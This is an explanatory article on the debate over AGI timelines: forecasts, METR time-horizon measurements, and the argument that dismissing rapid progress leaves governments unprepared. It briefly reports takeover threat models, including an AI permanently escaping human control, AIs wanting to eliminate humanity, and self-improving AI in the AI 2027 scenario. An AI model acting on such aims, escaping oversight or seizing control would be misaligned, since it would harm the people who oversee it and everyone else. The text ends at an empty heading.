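# Skepticism about rapid AI progress and the argument that it gives a false sense of security

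## The terms of the dispute and how opinion has swung since 2024

Researchers, company heads and outside commentators disagree about how soon artificial intelligence will be able to do most of people's intellectual work. Some think it could happen within a few years. Some of them also argue that dismissing such forecasts as hype is harmful, because governments and employers who are told to expect little change will not prepare for it. Skeptics answer that today's systems have deep limits and that economies absorb new technology slowly, and some add that alarm is also harmful.

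AI at that level is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and a forecast of when it will arrive is called a timeline. A timeline is a probability distribution that gives, for each year, the chance that AGI will exist by then. Someone with short timelines thinks AGI has a substantial chance of arriving within ten years, and often within five. A skeptic doubts that AGI is near but may still think AI is useful or dangerous. Dismissing short timelines means treating them as too unlikely to plan for, and not every skeptic does this. For example, a skeptic might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 and still plan for that possibility.

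### Dates and definitions

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The 50% date is his median. Now suppose a second forecaster who also has a median of 2034 but is much surer of it: 25% by 2031, 75% by 2038, and only 2% by 2027. If a reporter asks each of them for a year, both will answer 2034 and appear to agree. A ministry deciding what it must have ready by 2027 would hear one chance in four from Alexander and one in fifty from the other. Much of the argument about preparing early is an argument over that early tail, and medians alone cannot settle it. (Nor is the median the same thing as the likeliest story. Alexander's has AGI arriving in about 2031.)

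Dates also depend on what counts as AGI. Alexander means AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of predicting world events), uses a much stricter definition. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put its arrival at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

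Alexander's median is sixteen years earlier, but the gap doesn't directly measure the disagreement because the two forecasts use different tests. An AI that could do the work of most accountants, paralegals and analysts but was hopeless in a handful of other professions would satisfy Alexander and fail the institute's test. So would an AI that could do everything, but at ten times a human salary. The 2050 figure also applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute also asked when more than half of its panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which could well happen some time after AGI arrives.

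Other forecasters define AGI differently. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the definition on Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, is too strict in one way and too loose in another. It includes robotics, so an AI could do most remote jobs and still not qualify. But it leaves out long stretches of independent work and new scientific insight, so an AI that qualified could still be unable to do most of those jobs. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, says AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report 2026* with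 the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in the Korean-language *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich doesn't define AGI, so there is no agreed way to grade the prediction a year later.

The date when AI can do a job is also separate from the date when it is widely used to do it. Economists who study AI tend to stress how slow diffusion is, meaning the spread of a technology into everyday use. Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be less than three years and a 50% chance that it will be less than ten. So even if his 2034 forecast is exactly right, most offices could still run on human staff in 2040.

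### Four claims inside the word "hype"

While preparing *Beyond the AI Hype*, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, asked colleagues and specialists in the EU what they meant by "AI hype" and got no common answer. Some meant start-ups whose valuations had grown faster than their profits, some meant organisations that put an AI label on ordinary work, and others meant forecasts of what AI will do and how dangerous it will be. Four claims need to be kept separate in the dispute over timelines: that AI products do not work, that investors overpay for AI companies, that AGI is far off, and that people exaggerate the dangers.

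Skeptical claims about AI are often made together. In a January 2026 podcast episode, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours described a story that he thinks circulates particularly among journalists and academics: OpenAI's GPT-5 was a massive failure, progress has more or less stopped, AI makes nobody more productive, and the companies may soon go bankrupt. He thinks this story is plainly wrong. But a person can believe any one of the four claims without believing the others.

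The Centre for Future Generations sees inflated valuations and other signs of a bubble, but in the same report it calls the technical advances genuine and thinks AI could transform society within years. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AGI is further off than influential forecasts predict, because AI does far worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than on benchmarks. He also calls its real-world abilities impressive. Somebody else might find today's chatbots too unreliable for office work and still expect researchers to fix that by 2030. That person could also be worried in the meantime, since an unreliable system does harm if a hospital relies on it.

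How dangerous AI will be is also a separate question from when AGI will arrive. Alexander predicts when AGI will arrive and separately estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity, given the effort companies now put into safety. A reader could accept every date in his essay and still put that chance at 1%.

Evidence therefore has to be judged against the specific claim in dispute. Fast-growing revenue, for example, is good evidence against the claim that nobody wants the products but weak evidence against the claim that AGI is decades away.

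### Scaling and the time horizon

Most of the technical argument concerns scaling, or improving AI by adding computing power, data or running time. According to Wiblin, the companies have scaled one thing after another, each until the returns declined. They first trained models to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, then used human ratings to turn those models into helpful assistants. The reasoning models of late 2024 gave them two more things to scale.

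One was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts at a hard problem in mathematics or coding, an automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones. This takes a lot of computing power relative to what the model learns, because it may reason for hundreds of pages and get back only a single mark of right or wrong. The other was inference scaling, which means letting the model think for longer before it answers ("inference" means running a finished model). A company pays for training once, but it pays for longer thinking every time somebody asks a question.

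The measure forecasters cite most often is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs for it. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks. This refers to the time a human expert would need, and the model itself may take more or less.

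### The swings

People began shortening their AGI forecasts in late 2024, prompted by OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Hassabis spoke of AGI in three to five years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought that what he called a country of geniuses in a data centre was quite likely within two or three years. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and then rapidly improves itself, reached a very large audience. Wiblin notes that the excitement somewhat exceeded what people believed, since even the scenario's writers expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than their story did.

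In the second half of 2025, expectations of rapid AI progress weakened. Companies had hoped that skills learned on checkable problems would carry over to messier tasks, such as booking a flight or organising an event, but mostly they did not. Analysts also came to think that much of the improvement had come from longer thinking, which nobody could afford to multiply again. The Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later. Wiblin reads this as a fair reflection of the industry's mood, "not cataclysmic". Still, the expected wait had grown from six and a half years to nearly eight, even though a year had passed. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares named forecasters who had published at least two estimates. It shows that the forecasts from Amodei and *AI 2027* also moved later during 2025, and that only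 Benjamin Todd's moved earlier.

Even when expert timelines were at their longest, they would have seemed bold a few years earlier. Wiblin cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, both long-standing skeptics, had gone from speaking of decades to saying about ten years.

Opinion reversed within weeks of Wiblin's recording. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had spread widely over the winter holidays, and on the same day in early February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that was much better at long tasks with many steps. Both companies claimed that their new models had helped build themselves. In January, Cotra had forecast time horizons for the end of the year, but by early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. Everyone in FutureSearch's comparison who revised a forecast between January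 and April moved it to an earlier date.

Opinion had clearly shifted, but it was less clear whether the technology itself had sped up. In an update that February, Wiblin suspected that opinion was swinging too far, as he thought it had in the other direction. He suggested that part of the swing came from wider adoption, which can feel like faster progress, because the models may have become good enough to be worth deploying in ordinary workplaces. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributes it to the reasoning models, which had also started the first swing. Todd looked at the spring's results in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and judged it too early to tell.

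By October, shorter timelines had gained ground again. Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that he now expected AGI in two to three years. He had said three to five years in early 2025 and, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May. His forecasts thus lengthened and then shortened, as opinion in general did, though The Free Press Journal warns that outlets give different accounts of his earlier estimates. Later in October, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions, including his own, and concluded that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected too little progress.

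The sharpest move came on November 5, when METR published the results of an eleven-week assessment by four researchers it had sent to Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and warned that its index may overstate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, so outsiders can do little to narrow that range.

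Five days later, the *AI 2027* team revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Lifland's median for this had been about 2030. They also give a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They name METR's report as the largest reason for the change, so a good part of this swing rests on evidence the public cannot inspect.

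Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures the same month. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two and thinks the industry should probably slow down now. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how far the tone had shifted, but reports that most people in the AI safety community still place the extreme risks a few years away rather than a few months.

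Some who share the concern thought the reaction excessive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that others have begun to treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. He is just as impatient with people who needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings when they appeared, but two weeks later, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he thought people were drawing too much from them. METR studied how far AI speeds up AI research. Skeptics with long timelines mostly dispute a later step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything, because they expect that step to require data from other fields, where data is slow to obtain. Tadepalli argues that METR's report gives nobody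 a reason to change their mind about that step.

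## The argument that dismissing rapid progress creates false security

The argument about false security concerns planning. In its early versions, the argument is that people who put off planning until they are sure AGI is near will wait too long. These versions don't include the claim that AGI is near.

### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the best-known early version of this argument, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". MIRI announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. In later variations, students responded 75% of the time when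 alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference.

According to Yudkowsky, each student looked to the others for a cue while trying to seem calm, and so saw only calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expects many signs that AGI is near, but none that works like a fire alarm. He thinks people will be able to dispute every sign, so anyone who waits for one that everybody accepts will wait until it is too late to do much.

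Yudkowsky also argues that even experts can't tell when a big development is close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, three years before he did it himself. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also said flight was decades away when it really was, but he argues that not knowing how to build something feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty. Two famous misjudgements can't show how common such misjudgements are. If he is right, his argument also counts against confident short timelines. He accepts this, and says that people can rarely predict the timing of such developments more than a year or two ahead.

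Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any. The other named a score of 80% or more on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. Systems were then scoring 50% to 60%, and within months one had reached about 70%. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel's confidence wasn't based on a model of future progress. It's a good question, but someone sure that AGI is two years away should have to answer the reverse.

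Computer scientist Oren Etzioni thinks certain achievements will serve as warnings, like canaries in a coal mine, coming well before human-level AI and leaving ample time to respond. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum discussion of his case, lists three conditions for this to work: human-level AI must be far off, superintelligence must not follow it very quickly, and there must be a long gap between the warnings and the arrival of AGI. If any of these conditions fails, his own reasoning supports worrying much sooner.

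So far the milestones have mostly gone the way Yudkowsky expected. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, people had proposed that AGI would be imminent once AI could play chess or Go, pass a Turing test, create art or drive a car. AI has since done all of these, and few people took any of them as the signal. Yudkowsky also thought it might become acceptable to say that AGI was ten years off only very shortly before it arrived. By 2025 even prominent skeptics were saying about ten years, so either AGI is close or he overestimated how embarrassing it would be to say so. METR's report on Anthropic came closer to an alarm than anything before it, but within two weeks people were arguing about what it meant.

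### Newton's two camps

On 5 December 2024, after attending an AI conference in Berkeley in late November, the technology journalist Casey Newton published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in Platformer. He had noticed a large gap between critics who post about AI on social networks and in newsletters and critics who build or study it. He associates the first group with the view that AI is "fake and sucks" and the second with the view that it is "real and dangerous", and he sides with the second.

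He says the "fake and sucks" camp thinks that language models predict text without understanding it, that scaling has begun to yield smaller gains, that the companies may never overcome these limits, and that investors will therefore probably never get their money back. According to him, its members conclude from this, usually without saying so, that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever.

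Much of his own case is about whether AI is "real", meaning a genuine innovation that can support a large and profitable industry. He cites ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and technology companies' plans to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the following year. He also lists AI achievements from 2024, such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. Like the companies' revenue, these achievements are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

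Newton's main charge is that these critics are "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while developers keep extending those abilities. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, had published questions that earlier versions of GPT got wrong, and GPT-4 later got them all right. Marcus told Newton that newer models had been trained on the published examples and still missed slight variations. Newton fears that a steady supply of blunders will lead readers to see even a $200-a-month ChatGPT subscription as a sign of desperation, and to take "phony comfort" in the idea that the whole business will soon disappear.

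Newton thinks harm is increasing as AI becomes more capable. He cites Amazon's chief security officer, who said attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months. These figures include every attempt, so they don't show how much of the rise was due to AI.

Newton wrote that nobody knows for sure whether current models will lead to superintelligence, though Mind Matters (2024) summarised his essay as insisting that it was coming soon. He thinks it's fine to hope that scaling stops working, because that would give everyone more time. He asks only that people spend some of their time planning for the possibility that it keeps working.

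### Progress that users don't see

A month after Newton blamed a kind of critic, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) gave an explanation that didn't depend on critics. In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, published in *TIME*, he argued that AI was improving fastest at things most people never ask it to do.

In June 2023, the best model barely beat chance on a set of PhD-level science questions. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 outscored human experts on them. On a test of fixing real problems in open-source software, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. METR also compared AI agents with expert engineers on new machine-learning tasks. The agents did better when both had two hours. The median engineer won when both had longer, but the best agents still beat well over a third of the experts at eight hours.

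Someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinners would notice almost none of this. They would see that it still made things up and couldn't count the letters in "strawberry", and skeptics would point out other mistakes. Lovely feared that the public and policymakers would judge AI by what they could see and stop paying attention. He reported a view common among both supporters and opponents of regulation, that the US government wouldn't impose safeguards without a "warning shot", an incident serious enough to force it to act. In his worst case, an AI system permanently escapes human control before any such incident happens or before anyone heeds one.

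Lovely thought the press was making matters worse. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 with record scores on several of the hardest benchmarks, and many mainstream news sites didn't mention it. In a companion piece, Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), he added that several major outlets had run headlines the next day suggesting that progress was slowing. He thought the stories together misled readers, though he didn't fault them individually and thought some contained important reporting. He also admitted that the previous June he had predicted that the next generation of models would disappoint.

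AI did improve sharply on tests that ordinary users never see, and this is the first and best-supported step in the argument. Lovely had less evidence that this progress was already speeding up science. He had cited a paper which found that materials scientists discovered 44% more materials with AI's help, but MIT later disowned the paper and *TIME* removed the reference. The last and weakest step is the claim that politicians are relaxed because they don't see the progress. Lovely documents what newspapers printed but gives no evidence that it affected what any politician believed.

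Progress can also become visible later, as it did when Claude Code spread among programmers. The mechanism Lovely describes may therefore only delay people's recognition of progress. Whether a delay of a year or so matters depends on how long it takes to prepare.

### The argument in four premises

Taken together, the three writers' arguments come to something like this:

1. There is a non-negligible probability that AI will progress rapidly to AGI within the next few years.
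2. When people dismiss that possibility, they and those who listen to them prepare less than they otherwise would.
3. Useful preparation takes a long time, and nobody can count on the doubt clearing up early enough to start then.
4. Being unprepared for rapid progress would cost more than preparing for rapid progress that doesn't happen, by enough to outweigh its lower probability.

If all four are true, dismissing rapid progress is a mistake even for somebody who thinks it probably won't happen. Suppose an official in a labour ministry puts the chance at one in ten. She can still have a plan drafted for sudden job losses and spend nearly all of her budget on other things. The argument is directed at a colleague who treats the chance as zero and so has no reason to ask for the plan.

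The first premise is a factual claim about AI. The relevant evidence is technical and concerns the limits of today's systems, whether the measured trends will continue, and how accurate past forecasters have been.

The second claim is also factual, but it is about people. Surveys, experiments, and the decisions of governments and funders could provide evidence for or against it. Knowing how large language models work doesn't help to test it.

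The third depends on how long it takes to write laws, negotiate treaties or train inspectors, and on how much warning there will be. Yudkowsky and Etzioni disagree about how much warning to expect. If Etzioni's canaries are reliable, a government could safely leave much of this work until later.

Premise four is only partly empirical. Economists can estimate the cost of preparing and, with much more difficulty, the cost of being caught unprepared. But deciding how much to spend to avoid a small chance of disaster also requires a value judgement.

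### Comfort, evidence and cost

The phrase "phony comforts" combines three charges against skeptics: that they believe what comforts them, that the evidence for their belief is poor, and that the belief will do harm if it is wrong. Each charge needs separate support. Suppose a man with chest pain decides that it's indigestion because he is afraid of hospitals. His fear explains his belief, but it isn't evidence about his heart, and he may well be right. He should probably still go to hospital because being wrong could be so harmful, even if he had reached his view calmly and on good evidence.

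Yudkowsky thinks that people who call AGI too uncertain to act on are often just afraid of looking foolish. As a check, he suggests they imagine that everyone, themselves included, gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and agrees on what should be done. If acting would feel much easier in that case, uncertainty wasn't what was stopping them. This test may well expose a bad reason for waiting, but it doesn't show how far away AGI is.

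Critics have made the same kind of charge against believers. In "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019), Jessica Taylor, who had previously worked at MIRI, argued that various pressures push people towards short timelines. People who say AGI is near attract money and attention, and outsiders can't check the reasoning of insiders who keep it private for safety's sake. Some of the people who commented on her essay thought the pressure ran the other way. Long timelines were then the respectable view among AI researchers, many of whom feared losing credibility and funding if a bubble burst. Another commenter said that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, and that bias among business executives was no reason to reject their arguments. (Somebody else pointed out that nonprofits and universities also do well out of new dangers, because people then come to them for advice.)

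The same commenter complained that one could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards nearly any conclusion. Taylor disagreed. But she had said in her essay that she would have written a very different one, or none at all, if she had thought the technical arguments that AGI was coming soon had merit. Her case therefore rested on a judgement about the technology, and she used incentives to explain why so many people had, in her view, got it wrong. Six years later, one participant in the discussion returned to say that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. The "boosters", whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 that people underrated it.

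### The replies to Newton

In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus complained at length about how Newton had described him but accepted Newton's main advice. He thought that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about the limits of scaling would be reason to start preparing immediately. He wanted a global treaty and noted that treaties tend to take a decade. He also said he had always expected AGI to arrive eventually, just not soon. Marcus thus accepts the third and fourth premises and treats the first as true enough to act on, but he denies that people like him make anyone complacent.

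He also objected to the assumption that an AI must be clever to be dangerous. A model with no regard for facts can produce effective propaganda, and one that makes things up could do terrible harm if an army used it to choose targets.

Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, develops this point in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. He distinguishes technologies that cause trouble because they work, on a much larger scale than anyone planned for, from technologies that spread into important institutions even though they don't work. His example of the second kind is ShotSpotter, a network of sensors meant to locate gunfire for police. Early critics worried about surveillance and assumed the system worked. Police departments spent millions on it, but its error rates stayed too high for police to rely on it, and a 2024 audit in New York found that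 it was wasting officers' time.

Newton's argument covers only the danger of expecting too little from AI, but a government that expects too much can just as easily have a false sense of security and be unprepared. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. A health service that had taken his advice would now be short of radiologists.

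Karpf grants that skeptics have often refused to admit how quickly AI was improving, and that Newton is entitled to be frustrated. But boosters have been wrong too, and Karpf would judge a wrong prediction more harshly the more money and power there was behind it. Sam Altman's promise that AI will "solve all of physics" helps OpenAI raise money, and nobody gets that money back if the promise fails. Karpf's standard seems a fair way to decide whom to hold to account, but it doesn't help determine which forecasts are true.

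Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, objected that Newton had lumped very different people together. His *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* sorts skeptics into at least nine groups by the count of Willison (2024), who is one of the people classified. They include cognitive scientists who doubt that scaling alone will lead to AGI, artists, teachers, researchers who study AI's effects on oppressed groups, and a moderate "Princeton school" that likes AI and rejects predictions of doom. Marcus has his own category. For nearly every group, Riley asks whether its members think AI is fake or sucks. He answers "no" for all but the "neo-Luddite" critics of Silicon Valley, for whom he answers "kind of". When he pressed Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only neo-Luddites.

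Newton's label clearly doesn't fit most of these people, but Riley's question isn't quite the one that matters for preparation, because a linguist could think language models are real and fascinating and still consider AGI by 2030 too unlikely to plan for.

Edward Ongweso Jr., a writer on technology and finance, argues in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots* (2024) that Newton's own framework offers phony comfort. He says its two camps are useless for understanding AI because they leave out the industry's finances, its political economy and the harm it already does. In his view, a journalist who mainly asks whether AI is "real", and answers by counting users, could overlook deepfakes and assassination drones as long as the chatbots stayed popular.

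Paris Marx went furthest, calling AGI "little more than a sci-fi dream" in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* and disagreeing with Marcus that it will arrive at all. Marx thinks belief in superintelligence leads to regulation that suits the industry, and that Altman promoted the idea for this reason once governments began to discuss rules. On this view premise two is backwards, because a public that dismissed superintelligence would be better placed to deal with AI's actual harms. Marx also points out that Newton came to regret keeping an open mind about cryptocurrency, where the skeptics turned out to be right. That is a reason to be wary of Newton's judgement, but AI's prospects don't depend on what happened to cryptocurrency.

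Newton answered his critics in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*. According to Karpf, Newton still considered his two camps fair. Marcus replied in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* that skeptics had never denied that AI was improving, only that it was improving as fast as before. Newton also had some support from Doug Belshaw, who thought, in *Anti-anti-AI sentiment*, that much of the hostility to AI was ill-informed and that many of the people expressing it had barely used the tools.

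### Whether doubt makes people complacent

The strongest point in these replies is that many skeptics want more regulation, which is a good answer to anyone who says that skeptics themselves are complacent. Marcus wants a dedicated regulator and a treaty. The Princeton school wants governments to gather evidence and pass laws, and several of Riley's other groups spend much of their time documenting harm.

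But premise two is also about the people who listen to skeptics. Newton concedes that Marcus doesn't hold the "fake and sucks" view, but says his arguments are "extremely useful" to those who do. Marcus thinks it absurd to hold him responsible for what unnamed people make of his work. He's right that it would be unfair to blame him, but writers often have effects they don't intend. A busy legislator might remember ten of Marcus's examples of chatbots getting things wrong and never reach the paragraph about the treaty.

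Surveys could measure how often this happens, but neither Newton nor Lovely cites one. Asking the same people when they expect AGI and how much they want governments to prepare for it could easily mislead, because people who distrust technology companies may both doubt their forecasts and want to regulate them. Doubters might therefore favour more regulation even if doubt itself made people relax. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the participants a skeptical article to read, and then ask everyone about specific measures, such as emergency plans or inspections of AI companies.

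Yudkowsky has since pointed to what he considers a real case of long timelines leading to too little preparation. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he says he believes that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, expected AGI much too late and that this expectation controlled its funding. He invited others to check this, and some disagreed. One commenter recalled that in 2020 Ajeya Cotra's median for transformative AI was 2050, while in 2017 Yudkowsky had bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 2030. The commenter didn't think it obvious that her forecast had held up worse than his. The foundation did fund preparation, and Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay directs readers to its AI fellowship. Long timelines may have made it spend less, or spend on the wrong things, but it hadn't dismissed the problem.

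Crude dismissal could also reduce preparation by undermining calls for regulation. Willison (2023) quotes Danilo Campos's warning that people who call AI useless lose all credibility with anyone who has found it useful, and damage the credibility of other critics too. If so, people who mock chatbots could make it harder for Marcus to win support for the regulator he wants.

What people want to prepare for also matters. Rules against biased hiring software would be worth having even if AGI never arrived, but would help little if AI took over most office work in 2028. Marcus's treaty is meant for that sort of future. Marx, who regards AGI as a fantasy, has no reason to want a treaty about it, however strictly he would regulate the AI that companies sell today.

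## The case that short timelines deserve serious weight

People who treat AGI within ten years as too unlikely to plan for have often had a respectable reason. Forecasts of it used to depend on intuition, or on long arguments in which every step was open to dispute. Stefan Schubert's *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) accepts this reason but argues that the same caution now favours taking short timelines seriously. He calls this caution epistemic conservatism, which means trusting clear, measured trends more than theories. He thinks it may well have favoured long timelines ten or even five years ago. Since then, researchers have started to measure what AI can do and customers have started to pay for it, and both capabilities and spending are rising steeply. Schubert grants that these trends could break, but he doesn't think it is cautious to rule out short timelines by assuming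 that they will.

### Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra tried to make AI forecasting more rigorous with a model known as Bio Anchors. The model forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", roughly AI that would change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used estimates of how much computation a human brain performs to work out how much might be needed to train an AI of comparable ability. She then projected trends in computing to estimate when that training would become feasible. Her median estimate was around 2052.

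The trends in computing were real, but the link to the brain was theoretical. One can compare training an AI to the learning a person does over a lifetime, or to the evolution of human intelligence, which involved vastly more computation. Schubert points out that such choices moved the forecast by several decades. Someone who distrusts theory could reasonably have ignored the forecast.

METR's time horizon relies on fewer disputable assumptions because it measures what AI systems do, not what goes into them. Readers still have to decide whether METR's tasks resemble real work, but they don't have to accept any view about neurons. Using revenue as evidence requires even less theory. Many economists expect modest growth even if AI advances quickly, but Schubert gives surveys of them less weight because he thinks they haven't considered the question for long.

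### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range from ones that take a person about a second to ones that take more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an estimate. An AI model attempts each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

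METR next fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time humans need:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, as the definition of h requires. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6. The curve therefore gives it a chance of roughly 80% on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task.

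A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to METR's first measurement of GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR (2026) re-estimated its series in January with more tasks, and has since added newer models:

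| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
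| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | none usable |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 date from January. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a fifth. It also warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the Mythos figure is a lower bound.

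### How fast the horizon is growing

METR's January estimates show the time horizon doubling about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, so changing the tasks alone shortened the estimate by about a fifth. Schubert uses a doubling time of three months, and many others use four.

METR counts a working month as 167 hours, which is about 14 times Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, or 3.8 doublings. Starting from February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, AI would reach a one-month horizon in January 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, in May 2027 if it doubles every four months, and in May 2028 if it doubles every seven months.

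This means succeeding half the time on well-specified tasks, nearly all of them in software. Few employers would hand over a month's work to a system that fails half the time. Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% success was a little over an hour, about seven doublings short of a 167-hour work month. At the same three rates, those doublings would take about 21, 29 or 50 months, with the slowest ending in spring 2030.

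On 20 November METR published newer measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), having added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The paper concludes that the abilities AI needs for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

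### Objections to the measurements

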